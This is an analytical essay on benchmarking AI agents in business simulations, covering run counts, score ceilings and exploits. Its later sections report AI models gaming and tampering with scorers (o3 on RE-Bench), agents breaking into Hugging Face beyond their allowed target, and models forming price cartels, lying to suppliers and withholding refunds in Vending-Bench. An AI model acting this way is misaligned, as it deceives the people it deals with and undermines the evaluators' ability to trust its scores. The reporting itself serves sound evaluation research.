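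Astra is probably better at running the shop, but Opus 5 would still win some years. If both models' results follow a normal distribution and the ± is a standard error, a one-year Opus 5 run would beat a one-year Astra run about 20% of the time.

### How many runs a fair comparison needs

The number of runs needed for each model depends on how much the results vary and how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect:

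n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (CV / d)² = 15.7 × (CV / d)²

Here CV is the coefficient of variation and d is the difference between the two means as a fraction of the mean. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the models are equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size d. The 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both averages. The formula assumes that runs are independent, that both models' scores vary equally and that the averages are roughly normally distributed.

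With a coefficient of 0.3 and a 20% difference, n is 15.7 × 2.25, or 35.3, which rounds up to 36.

| Coefficient of variation | To detect a 10% difference | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 36 runs | 9 runs | 2 runs |
| 0.3 | 142 runs | 36 runs | 6 runs |
| 0.5 | 393 runs | 99 runs | 16 runs |
| 1.0 | 1,570 runs | 393 runs | 63 runs |

The smallest entries are too low, because two runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation properly. At a coefficient of variation of 0.3, five runs can reliably detect only differences of more than about 50%. That is enough to tell a good agent from a very poor one, but seldom enough to rank the agents at the top of a leaderboard.

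At $810 a run, 36 runs of Astra cost about $29,000. The model it is compared with also needs 36 runs, which would add $3,700 for GPT-6 Sol or $17,000 for Claude Opus 5.5. An evaluator can save some money by running the cheaper model more often and Astra less often. For example, 25 runs of Astra and 69 of Sol cost $27,400, compared with $32,900 for 36 of each, and give slightly more precision.

That would detect a 20% difference, but Astra leads GPT-6 Sol by only 7%. If the ± is a standard error and Sol varies as much as Astra does, confirming that lead would take about 77 runs of each model and cost $70,000. If the ± is a standard deviation, 16 runs of each would be enough and would cost less than $15,000.

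Heavy tails also break the assumption that average scores are normally distributed. When profits compound, an evaluator can often improve the test by comparing the logarithms of final balances, which are much less lopsided. The result then applies to the ratio of the geometric means, and bankrupt runs are again a problem because zero has no logarithm.

### What researchers do with a few runs on many games

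Reinforcement-learning researchers had the same problem with Atari games. Agarwal and colleagues write that five runs on each of more than 50 games can take over 1,000 days on one graphics processor, so few laboratories can do more.

To see what a laboratory with only a few runs might report, researchers trained five methods 100 times on each of the 26 games in the Atari 100k benchmark, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the collection. Published medians had put a method called OTR above one called DER, but the larger collection suggested that DER might be better. Even two sets of 100 runs of the same method could differ by 20% on the median. Detecting a real 25% improvement took about 25 runs, and a 10% improvement took about 100.

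"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends three tools, including the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the pooled scores from all runs on all games. With 26 games and five runs of each, that is about 65 of the 130 scores.

The same method applied to five runs of one business drops the best and worst runs and averages the other three. In the earlier example, it gives $2,000 and ignores the $40,000 run, and it would also ignore a single bankruptcy. Dropping extremes is reasonable when an odd score on one Atari game is weak evidence about the algorithm being tested, but a business owner may need to know about the extremes most.

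A performance profile plots the fraction of runs above each possible score. In the same example, the curve is at 100% just below $2,000, then falls to 20% and stays there up to $40,000, where it drops to zero. When two agents' curves cross, one is better at avoiding low scores and the other at reaching high ones, which a single average would hide. On the Atari games, Rainbow exceeded thresholds below twice the human reference more often than a method called IQN, but IQN exceeded higher thresholds more often. A single run moves the curve by less than one percentage point when there are 130 scores but by 20 points when there are five, so a profile of five runs shows little more than a list of their balances would.

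The third tool, the stratified bootstrap, estimates uncertainty by reusing the runs. For each game, a computer draws five scores at random from the five available, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the overall result and repeats the whole process thousands of times. The range that contains the middle 95% of these results is the confidence interval. "Stratified" means that the computer draws separately within each game.

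Agarwal and colleagues checked the bootstrap on DER by drawing sets of runs from a pool of 200 and counting how often the interval contained the value for the whole pool. The intervals were good with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that the bootstrap is less useful for a single task with few runs, because a handful of scores can poorly represent all the scores the agent might get.

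The bootstrap can fail badly, as the example with the $40,000 run shows. Its interval for the mean in that example is $2,000 to $24,800, which is wide enough to show that the mean is uncertain. But if each run has a one-in-five chance of reaching $40,000, a five-run test will include no such run 33% of the time. All five balances are then $2,000, and the interval runs from $2,000 to $2,000. The evaluator would report no uncertainty about the mean, although the true average is $9,600.

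These tools work well on Atari because researchers test each method on many games. Designers of business simulations could similarly build many different markets. Thirty runs spread over ten markets would allow a stratified bootstrap and show whether an agent's lead depends on one particular market.

### Shared seeds and paired comparisons

Evaluators can also give two agents the same seeds and compare them one seed at a time. As with two accounts trading in the same market, subtracting one result from the other removes some of the luck they share. When the two agents' results have a correlation of ρ across seeds, the number of runs needed falls to:

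n = 15.7 × (CV / d)² × (1 − ρ)

A correlation of 0.5 reduces the 36 runs in the earlier example to 18. A correlation of 0.1 reduces them only to 32, so sharing seeds hardly helps.

Scores from paired runs correlate strongly only if luck in the environment causes much of the variation. E-Commerce Bench already gives every run the same events, so pairing its runs would add nothing. The remaining variation comes from each model's own randomness, which is separate for the two models. In Vending-Bench 2, the suppliers are played by a language model, so they would also respond differently to the two agents even if the weather were the same.

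Shared seeds also work better if each random event is tied to a particular date. If the simulator takes the next number from a list each time, an agent that lists one extra product in January uses up an extra number and changes every later event. In Fan and colleagues' demand formula, each random number belongs to one product on one day, so two agents can make different decisions in January and still get the same random numbers in March.

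Five pairs are too few to establish a difference between two agents by counting wins alone. If the agents are equally good, one of them will win all five about 6% of the time, so even winning all five doesn't meet the usual 5% threshold. The sizes of the five differences add information, but a test that uses them depends on assumptions about their distribution that can't be checked with only five values.

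Agarwal and colleagues argue that fixing seeds doesn't show whether a method would work under other random conditions, and that the chosen seeds may favour some methods. All 90 runs in E-Commerce Bench used a single seed, so they all had the same year, with the same storms, sales and suppliers. GPT-5.6 Sol clearly earned the most in that year, but the results can't show how often it would do so in other years.

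### Reporting the worst run

A company that plans to rely on one agent may care more about the agent's worst result than its average. Backlund and Petersson therefore list the lowest net worth among each model's runs. Their human player ranked first by that measure, with $844 compared with $476 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

But the person played only once. Even if a person and a model were equally good and equally variable, the person's one run would beat the worst of the model's five runs 83% of the time. Adding runs can lower the worst result but never raise it, so models should have the same number of runs when they are compared by their worst results.

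Gemini 2.0 Pro's mean and worst-run scores are both $273.70. Five runs would almost never end on the same amount, so the table presumably includes only one of them. If so, its worst-run score, like the person's, looks better than it should because it comes from a single run.

Five runs also miss many rare failures. A model that fails in one run out of ten will show no failure in 59% of five-run tests. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, an evaluator needs 29 runs, which would cost about $23,500 with Astra.

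## How far the best possible score lies above current scores

Enough runs can show that one agent is better than another, but not how much better an agent could be. The room for improvement depends on which of three limits counts as the best possible score.

### Three ceilings

The true maximum is the highest score the rules permit for a player who knows every hidden number and makes no mistakes. The skilled-player ceiling is the highest score a good player could reach with only the information the environment provides. The saturation level is the score above which the test no longer distinguishes better agents from worse ones.

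In the toy shop with 12 slots, these limits are close together. The true maximum was $21,720. A skilled player who made half the possible $60 a day for the first 30 days, while learning what customers want, and the full $60 a day after that would finish with $20,820. If luck alone moves good agents' averages by several hundred dollars, the test can't reliably tell them apart above roughly $20,000.

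On other tests, the human reference is well below the best possible score. In Blueprint-Bench 2, a floor-plan test from Andon Labs, a perfect plan scores 1, while the human reference and Gemini 4 Carbon both score 0.586. An architect might do much better than whoever set the reference. On Atari games, the median world record is about 44 times the usual human reference on the normalized scale.

A benchmark can also saturate far below what skilled players achieve. In *ALE-Bench*'s delivery problem, a shorter tour is always better until a program finds the shortest one. But Stanford AIMS Lab's version of *ALE-Bench* records only whether the judge accepted each program. Several GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 models score between 0.995 and 1 on that version, so it is saturated even though the tours could still get shorter.

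### How Andon Labs arrived at $63,000

Andon Labs published its estimate for Vending-Bench 2 in November 2025, when the best model finished the year with $5,478. It wanted to show how much a good player could make without doing anything extraordinary. The calculation has four steps:

1. The player sells the most profitable product that models had found in early runs, family-size Doritos.
2. It bargains suppliers down to half price.
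3. It spends 60 days collecting sales data and works out the best way to stock the machine.
4. It then makes $206 a day for 302 days.

The last step gives $62,212, or $62,712 with the starting $500, which Andon Labs rounds to $63,000. This estimate includes no gains from the other 63 days of the year, which makes it cautious, since GPT-6 Astra gains about $41 a day on average.

Epoch AI cites the $63,000 as evidence that even top models reach only a small fraction of "skilled-human performance", although nobody earned that amount. The only human result from the original version, $844, came from a newcomer, so it doesn't measure skilled performance either.

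### Testing the assumptions

The choice of product is reasonable because models had already found it. Andon Labs calls it conservative, since its real machines have sold tungsten cubes for $500. But simulated customers buy according to three numbers that GPT-4o makes up for each product. If those numbers led one customer a day to pay $500 for a cube that cost the agent $250, the cube alone would earn more than the whole estimate. If they led to one sale a month, the environment would round most days' sales down to zero. The true maximum therefore depends on the numbers GPT-4o would make up for products that no agent has listed yet.

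The estimate also requires the machine to sell 69 bags a day at a profit of $3 each. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, built a vending simulator from six months of records for 99 real machines, which each sold about 12 items a day. Andon Labs can look up the demand stored for each product, so its figure may well be right for its own simulation, but it is a poor guide to what a skilled person could earn from a real machine. The figure would be too high even for the simulation if Andon Labs gave every slot the profit of the best product, because demand is set per product and a second slot of Doritos would add stock but not demand.

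In the earlier soda example, halving the wholesale price from $1.40 to $0.70 raises the best possible profit for the day from $8.66 to $16.06. Andon Labs defends the assumption of half-price supply by pointing out that people often get goods for free from its real machines. But those people are customers persuading an AI shopkeeper, while the estimate depends on a buyer persuading a wholesaler.

Other evidence suggests smaller discounts. The E-Commerce Bench supplier in the earlier example would discount its asking price by at most 32%. In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs saw Claude Opus 5.5 pay $1.35 a soda and then get a different supplier to match an invented quote of $1.00, 26% less. Half price may still be possible when suppliers have no fixed minimum, but then the estimate partly measures how easily a language model gives in.

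Sixty days is enough time to find good prices. Suppose a product sells an average of 8 units a day, with a standard deviation of 2, and the agent charges one price for 30 days and 10% more for the next 30. With an elasticity of −1.5, sales fall by 1.2 units a day. The standard error of the difference is about 0.5, so the agent would probably notice the drop. It can test all its products at the same time, and a slightly wrong price costs little.

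Finding the best products is harder, because the agent has to order each one and wait for delivery before learning anything about its sales. Sixty days also cover only about two of the twelve monthly changes in demand. The newcomer who played the original version missed even the weekend peak.

Finally, assuming a steady $206 a day leaves out the late deliveries, supplier closures and refunds that Vending-Bench 2 added. The table shows how the estimate changes under other assumptions. Its figures are based on a normal wholesale price of $1.40 and on profit responding to discounts as it does in the soda example.

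| Assumptions | Profit over 302 days |
|---|---|
| Andon Labs' estimate | $62,200 |
| Out of stock a tenth of the time | $56,000 |
| 25% discount instead of half price | $46,800 |
| No discount | $33,500 |
| No discount, out of stock a tenth of the time | $30,200 |
| The same, with half the sales | $15,100 |
| Free goods | $99,700 |

The estimate falls to Astra's score only if there is no discount, shortages are frequent and sales are halved. An agent could therefore probably score much higher than Astra on Vending-Bench 2 by running the business better, but a maximum of twice Astra's score is about as plausible as one of four times.

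Free goods belong in the table because Andon Labs includes them in its description of a perfect strategy, in which the player stocks extremely valuable items, persuades the suppliers' language models to give them away, and exploits the sales equations. Going from half price to free adds about $37,500 in this example. The rules allow free goods, so this gain counts towards the true maximum, but it wouldn't come from better shopkeeping. A fair statement of headroom would give figures with and without such tricks.

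### When models might reach $63,000

Astra's $15,515 is about a quarter of the $63,000 estimate. The straight line on Andon Labs' leaderboard rises by $822 a month. At that rate, gaining the remaining $47,485 would take about 58 months, until July 2031.

The answer is very different if we assume steady percentage growth. The record rose from $5,478 in November 2025 to $15,515 in September 2026, or 2.83 times, which is a doubling every 6.7 months. At that rate, it would reach $63,000 after just over two more doublings, or about 13 months, in October 2027.

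The next record fell short of both projections. For mid-November, about two months after Astra's result, the straight line predicted about $17,200 and steady doubling about $19,100, but 新智元 gives Gemini 4 Carbon's result as $16,484. One result can't settle which curve is better. With Carbon's result as the endpoint, the doubling time lengthens to about seven and a half months, and the record would reach $63,000 in early 2028.

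The target is also uncertain. If the most a player could make without tricking suppliers were $30,200, scores would reach that amount in about 6 months at the original doubling rate, or about 18 months if they followed the straight line.

Neither curve explains why profits rise. Learning to bargain may raise an agent's profits a lot, but only once. Progress should slow if profits approach a real limit on what the machine can sell, but a model that found a way to get its stock for free could pass $63,000 in a single release. A new model can also earn less than the one it replaces, as Claude Opus 5.5 did. The projections are useful mainly for showing that the same few results fit a gap of either one year or nearly five.

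### A supermarket run with inside information

A firmer way to measure headroom is to find a strategy that scores higher, because the best possible score is at least as high as any score a person or program has reached under the rules.

*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a supermarket with 96 products and five possible suppliers for each. The products, prices and sales patterns come from the 1990s records of Dominick's, a grocery chain. The store starts with 30,000 in cash, pays 600 a day in rent and has shelf space for 40 products. The player orders stock, sets prices, and deals with returns, reviews and news that affects demand or costs.

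Zhang and colleagues compared seven language models with an "oracle", a program that follows fixed rules but can see information hidden from the models. The oracle stocks the two products in each of 20 categories that earned the most before the store opened. Every day, it does the following for each product:

1. It picks the supplier with the highest quality, and the cheapest one if several tie.
2. It sets the price that produced the highest average profit in past records.
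3. It estimates demand at that price and adjusts it for the day's news.
4. If stock has fallen to six days' expected sales or less, it orders more.

The oracle reads supplier quality and the effect of each news event directly from the simulator, whereas a language model has to infer quality from returns and customer ratings and guess how each news event will affect sales.

| Player | Days survived | Final net worth | Share of sold goods returned |
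|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 180 | 131,510 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 180 | 24,351 | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 180 | 10,121 | 8.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 130 | 792 | 12.3% |

The other four models lasted between 58 and 73 days. A store that never bought or sold anything could pay its rent for 50 days.

Every model, including GPT-5.5, ended with less than the 30,000 it started with, while the oracle more than quadrupled its money and finished with 5.4 times as much as GPT-5.5. Zhang and colleagues report only one run for each model, the one that survived longest among the harnesses they tried, so typical results were probably worse.

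These models could therefore score much higher without talking suppliers into giving away goods. But the oracle's score isn't the true maximum, as Zhang and colleagues say. At least one product ran short on 122 of the oracle's 180 days, so a better strategy could have sold more. They also tried several settings and kept the best ones, so the rules fit this store unusually well.

The oracle also doesn't show what a skilled player could achieve without inside information. Running the same rules with return rates in place of the hidden quality scores would give a better idea. The difference between the two versions' scores would show how much the hidden information is worth, and the gap between the new version and GPT-5.5 would be a fairer estimate of how much GPT-5.5 could improve.

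### A textbook rule that most models couldn't beat

AutoVend, published in October 2026, provides this fairer kind of reference. One agent manages 20 vending machines in workplaces, campuses, housing, shops and offices for 180 days. It starts with ¥40,000 and chooses from 1,372 products. Orders take three days to reach a shared warehouse, and each visit to a machine costs ¥35.

Shi and colleagues compared five language models with a program that sees only what the models can see. It decides how much to stock with the newsvendor rule, a standard formula from inventory management that weighs the cost of running out against the cost of having too much:

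share of demand periods to cover = cost of a missed sale / (cost of a missed sale + cost of an unsold item)

If a missed sale loses ¥4 in profit and an unsold item costs ¥1 in storage and spoilage, the rule is to stock enough to meet demand 80% of the time. The program estimates demand from the last 30 days, restocks weekly, and tests whether small price changes raise profit.

The program finished with ¥210,970. GPT-6.1 Sol beat it in all three of its runs, averaging ¥309,350, or 47% more. The other four models averaged between ¥91,520 and ¥148,430, and none of their 12 runs beat the program. Without GPT-6.1 Sol's results, the program's score might have looked like a sensible estimate of the best possible score.

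Shi and colleagues found that the program's result had a standard deviation of only about 1% across three seeds, so bad luck doesn't explain why GPT-6.1 Sol beat it. A rule like this is better used as a minimum standard. A model that scores below it clearly has room to improve, but scoring above it doesn't show whether a model is near the best possible score.

### Solving a simpler problem exactly

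A computer can sometimes find the exact best score for a simplified version of a problem that is too large to search in full, such as running 20 vending machines for a year. If the simplification only removes choices, the same score is possible in the full problem, so the true maximum is at least that high. If it only removes obstacles, the true maximum can't be higher than the simplified version's best score.

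At six points in a run, Shi and colleagues take the 20 sets of products that the agent has put in its machines as fixed and work out only which set should go to which site. There are about 2.4 quintillion possible arrangements, but standard algorithms for matching problems can find the best one without trying them all, as long as the profit from each set at each site can be calculated separately.

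GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest score of any model, but its arrangement of products was 7.05% worse than the best one, compared with 2.61% for the rule-based program. It could therefore have scored higher by swapping products between sites. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 had little to gain from rearranging their products because they had chosen poor ones, so a small gap doesn't always mean that a model is near its limit.

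In a similar check on prices, with products and stock held fixed, GPT-6.1 Sol's expected profit was about ¥30 per machine per day lower than it would have been with the best prices. Over 20 machines and 180 days, that is about ¥109,000, more than a third of its final assets. It probably couldn't have earned all of this, because changing today's price also changes how much is left to sell tomorrow. Even so, the highest score in AutoVend was some way below the best possible score.

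To find an upper limit, researchers would remove obstacles instead. AutoVend's published demand formula makes this possible for sales. On average, the number of purchases at a machine each day is:

U × W / (U + W)

W is the combined attractiveness of everything on the shelves. It rises with better products, fuller shelves and lower prices. U is fixed for each machine and reflects how likely customers are to buy nothing. As W grows, the result approaches U but never reaches it.

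Shi and colleagues estimate that a 10% rise in a shelf's attractiveness increases sales by about 3.2%. With that estimate, U is 1 / (1 − 0.318), or 1.47 times the machine's usual daily sales in the real records. An agent that filled every machine with perfect products and priced them near zero could therefore sell only 47% more than usual. Any further gain in profit would have to come from higher margins or lower costs, and higher prices would reduce sales. With the simulator's full list of costs, someone could convert this into an upper limit on profit.

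A similar calculation for Vending-Bench 2 would need a fixed list of products, because agents can now order almost anything they find online. It would also need a minimum price for each supplier. Andon Labs could then replace its $63,000 estimate with a limit that no agent could exceed.

### Programs that people spent ten years improving

When nobody can calculate the best possible score, the best human result is often the most natural reference. TIS-100 is a puzzle game about programming a tiny computer, and its players have competed for a decade to write better solutions. Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026) gave 16 language models the game and its manual, but not the players' leaderboard. Each model had one attempt at each of 55 puzzles, with 10 to 45 minutes to find a working program and improve it.

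The game counts the cycles a program takes to run, the processors it uses out of the computer's 12, and the instructions it contains. Lower is better for all three. Improving one number often makes another worse, so most puzzles have a frontier of many good solutions instead of a single best one.

Suppose players have found one program that takes 100 cycles, uses 5 processors and has 20 instructions, and another that takes 90 cycles, uses 6 processors and has 30 instructions. A new program with 95 cycles, 5 processors and 25 instructions sets no record on any measure, but it still extends the frontier because it is faster than the first program and smaller than the second.

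The models found 133 new frontier points on 18 of the 55 puzzles, each with a program that passed 100,000 tests. Three of the programs set outright records for the fewest cycles. This is good evidence that ten years of human effort had not reached the true limit on those puzzles. The total of 133 is less impressive than it sounds, though, because players who care mostly about records have less reason to look for every compromise between them.

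The models were also worse than the best players on most measures. Wincon measures how close a model comes to the community's records, with 100 for matching them. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.0 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 77.2, a difference too small to show which is better. Both models found new frontier points on 11 puzzles, so an agent can be well below the human records on average and still go beyond them on particular puzzles.

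The models improved on the best-known solutions, and within days players had studied the models' programs and improved most of them. Each TIS-100 puzzle must have a best possible solution, since 12 processors with 15 lines of code each allow only a finite number of programs. There are far too many programs to check, so a best-known solution shows only that the best possible one is at least that good.

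### Where apparently open scores end

Some open-ended scores have a maximum that agents had not come close to. BALROG's NetHack score has a maximum of 100%, which GPT-6 Astra's win would have earned. Win rate would now be a more useful measure, since Astra won one of three attempts, which is still short of reliable success.

Scores based on Minecraft milestones also have a maximum. If the list ends with finding a diamond, an agent that stops there scores the same as one that goes on to defeat the dragon. Adding the dragon to the list only raises that maximum. Even a count of different items has a maximum, because the game contains a limited number of them. Once agents reach the last milestone, evaluators can compare how quickly or reliably they do so, or ask them to build something instead.

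In Kaggle contests, the limit comes from the data. Suppose that among customers who look identical in the data, 30% cancel their subscription. The best prediction for each of them is a 30% chance of cancelling. Many contests score such predictions by log loss, which punishes confident mistakes heavily. The average loss would be:

−(0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.7 × ln 0.7) = 0.611

A team that already scores 0.620 can improve by only 0.009, to 0.611, however good its next model is. It could score lower on a particular set of test customers, but only by luck. Statisticians use the term "irreducible error" for the error that remains even with the best possible model. Its size is usually unknown for a real dataset, but a leaderboard can give a hint. In the three MLE-bench contests where the top score barely beats the median, hundreds of teams may already have been close to the limit.

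In tasks scored by speed, the computer's hardware limits the possible improvement. Suppose a training program takes 300 seconds and has to perform 3 × 10¹⁵ calculations on a chip that can do at most 10¹⁴ a second. The program can't finish in less than 30 seconds, so the largest possible speed-up is 10 times. A method that needs fewer calculations would raise that limit, and it is usually very hard to prove that no such method exists.

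Any step that the agent can't shorten also limits the speed-up. If reading the data takes 5% of the original time, making everything else instantaneous would make the program only 20 times faster. The 52-times speed-up that Anthropic reports for Claude Mythos Preview means that at least 98% of the original running time was avoidable.

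## High scores from simulator flaws and broken rules

An agent can raise an open-ended score in three ways without getting better at the task, and each needs a different remedy.

A simulator exploit takes advantage of a flaw in the environment. Suppose the toy shop's software accepts an order for −100 toys and pays the agent for them. The agent then makes money from a mistake that the programmer would fix once someone noticed it.

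A degenerate strategy can earn a high score without any such mistake in the software, because the score rewards something other than the intended task. Suppose the shop's owner adds $5 to the score for every new product on the shelves. An agent might then spend the year swapping products and hardly sell anything.

Finally, an agent may do things that the simulation permits but that would be wrong or illegal in the real world. For example, it might falsely tell a supplier that a competitor has offered a lower price. This lie could also work on a real supplier, so the extra profit may reflect some commercial skill, though one that an honest employer would not want.

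Some cases can be described as both dishonesty and a simulator flaw. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Sol kept goods that a supplier had delivered but never charged for. A shopkeeper who did this knowingly would be dishonest. But a real wholesaler would probably notice the missing payment, so the profit also depends on a simulated supplier that doesn't check its accounts.

### Why a missing maximum makes the problem worse

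Cheating on an exam can't raise a model's score above 100%, and each leaked answer adds only the credit for one question. Epoch AI uses 41 questions for FrontierMath Tier 4, so one leaked answer adds 2.4 percentage points.

A bank balance has no fixed maximum, so one run that exploits a flaw can dominate an agent's average. Suppose an agent ends nine legitimate runs with $10,000 each, then exploits a flaw in the tenth and ends with $1 million. Its average is $109,000, and more than 90% of that comes from the tenth run. The median is still $10,000, but it would also rise if the agent used the flaw in more than half of its runs.

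An exam score of 105% is obviously wrong, but no one can tell whether a balance of $109,000 is possible without calculating an upper bound. In the toy shop, that bound is $21,900, so any higher profit proves that something is wrong. The bound still wouldn't expose an agent that made $12,000 honestly and $5,000 from a flaw, because its total of $17,000 is below the limit.

### A boat race, Q\*bert and memorized games

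OpenAI's *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016) describes the best-known degenerate strategy, which an agent found in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. The agent, trained to maximize points, found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there to hit them repeatedly. It scored about 20% more than human players on average, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course.

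A 20% lead looks like the result of slightly better racing, so the score alone would not have revealed that the agent's boat never finished the race, but the lack of a finishing time would have.

In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours while being chased by enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents on it with evolution strategies, a method that tries many slightly altered copies of a network and moves towards the ones that score best. One agent learned to jump off the pyramid when an enemy was close behind. The enemy followed and died, which earned the agent enough points for an extra life, so it could repeat the trick indefinitely. The game was working normally, so this was a degenerate strategy rather than a bug.

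Another agent found a real bug in Q\*bert. It finished the first level and then hopped around in a seemingly random pattern. The game did not advance to the next level, the cubes began to blink, and the score rose to nearly 1 million points before time ran out. The usual human reference score is 13,455 points and random play scores 164, so 1 million points is a human-normalized score of about 7,500%.

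The bug worked in only some of the agent's games. Of 30 test runs from different starting conditions, 22 ended with low scores. If the other eight each reached 1 million and those 22 scored zero, the average would still be about 267,000, or 20 times the human reference, but the median would be zero.

A third problem with Atari is that the original console had no source of true randomness, so the same actions from the same starting point always produce the same game. Even without a bug or a badly chosen reward, a program can search for a high-scoring sequence of actions, store it and replay it without using the screen. Researchers used to begin each test with up to 30 idle actions, but that creates only about 30 different openings, which a program could also memorize.

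Machado and colleagues' remedy was sticky actions, which give the emulator a 25% chance on every frame of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A memorized sequence that needs 20 changes of action, each on an exact frame, will work as planned only 0.3% of the time (0.75²⁰). An agent that watches the screen can notice the delay and adjust. Sticky actions would not have stopped the boat from circling the lagoon, though, because circling doesn't require precise steering.

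### Tampering with the score on RE-Bench

These agents found their exploits through long trial and error, but a language model can read the scoring code, work out what it measures and deliberately interfere with it.

METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that several leading models had tampered with their scoring. OpenAI's o3 did so, or tried to, in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Broadly, it altered the code that measured its work or took an answer that the scorer held for comparison. On one problem, it did this in every run.

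On HCAST, METR's larger set of software tasks, the rate was only 8 in 1,087, or 0.7%. METR thinks the rate is higher on RE-Bench because agents there can see the whole scoring function. But agents that follow the rules also need to see their score to test and improve their ideas.

The tampering doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding what the user wanted. When METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched the user's wishes, it answered no every time. Asking it beforehand not to cheat made little difference.

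A 30% tampering rate matters even more with best-of-k scoring. If tampering were spread evenly over the problems, a set of 16 runs would include at least one tampered run 99.7% of the time. An evaluator who took the highest score without reading the logs would probably report a tampered run.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's investigation, published in August, found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. OpenAI then drew on the incident to build an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

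Google reports a similar improvement for Gemini 4 Carbon. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026), the model tried to cheat in 0.4% of cases on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, and never succeeded. At that rate, about 6% of 16-run sets would include at least one cheating attempt.

Both results come from the companies that sell the models. A model that doesn't cheat in any of 100 trials could still have a true cheating rate as high as 3%, so a score of zero doesn't show that it never cheats. The figures do suggest that developers can greatly reduce cheating once they measure it.

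### What agents did to make money in Vending-Bench

Most of the reported problems in Vending-Bench are misconduct rather than flaws in the code. They became widely known in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 set a record of $8,018. The business magazine Inc. quotes Andon's list of the model's behaviour, which includes fixing prices, deceiving rival shopkeepers, and lying to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds. In one case, the model offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to send it.

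The price-fixing took place in Vending-Bench Arena, where agents compete at one location. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 organized a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and denied doing so months later. When a competitor ran short of Kit Kats, Opus 4.6 raised its own price for them by 75%, according to Radio Royal. Unlike the cartel, that price increase is ordinary business and would be legal for most shops.

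Conduct has not improved steadily since then. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that the model still fixed prices, though less often, and had dropped the other habits. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* then reported that several of those habits had returned. Claude Fable 5 invented a competing distributor with lower prices and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. In Andon's other, unpublished business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

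Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. In a contest with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, the agents could email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. The technology site TechFeed reports that Opus 5 dropped one agreement with Kimi K3 without telling Kimi for a week, while both rivals undercut it.

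The 11 broken agreements are hard to judge. Breaking a promise to a business partner is usually wrong, but if the promise was to keep prices high, the law forbids making it, and customers gain when someone breaks it.

In September, Andon found no collusion by Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or Grok 4.7. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it each time. But all three models lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its old one had charged it lower prices for months. It had made up those prices by multiplying what it really paid by about 0.79, and it had dealt with the old supplier for only about three weeks.

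Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler that charged $2.55 to match a price of $2.45. Two steps later, it told another supplier that the wholesaler was already charging $2.45. In its notes, it also wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

### Whether misconduct explains the ranking

| Model | Average balance, alone | Lied to suppliers | Other conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No | None reported |
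| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes | Kept goods it wasn't charged for; sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes | Arena cartels; ignored refund requests |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes | Hid duplicate shipments; refused most refunds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | No | Broke two arena agreements |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes | Refused refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes | Arena cartel; unpaid refunds |
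| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | No | None reported |

The three models that didn't lie to suppliers averaged $10,886, and the five that did averaged $10,680. Lying isn't necessary for a high score, since Astra scored highest without any lie that Andon found. It doesn't guarantee one either, because Opus 4.6 lied and scored lower than two of the three models that didn't.

Price-fixing can't explain the balances in the table, because each agent ran the only machine and had no competitors. Vending Times lists $11,182 as Opus 5's result in the arena, but the model made that amount when it ran alone.

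Opus 4.6 finished $2,540 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, the previous record holder, and refused refunds explain little of that lead. Opus 4.6 credited its "refund avoidance" with saving hundreds of dollars over the year, but even $900 in savings would account for only about a third of the difference.

Lies to suppliers could affect scores more. An invented quote cut Opus 5.5's cost per can from $1.35 to $1.00, enough to raise the best possible profit in the earlier soda example by 38%. The fan site Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 also lied to suppliers and won a 40% price cut with a false promise of exclusivity. But an honest buyer might also have got a better price by asking a second supplier, so the lie may not account for all of the saving.

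Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 but earned less, and Andon's account suggests a reason other than honesty. At its maximum reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, which filled its context window and more than doubled how often the harness had to condense older material. It also did worse than expected on Blueprint-Bench 2, a floor-plan test that has no suppliers, so honesty with suppliers could not have lowered its score there.

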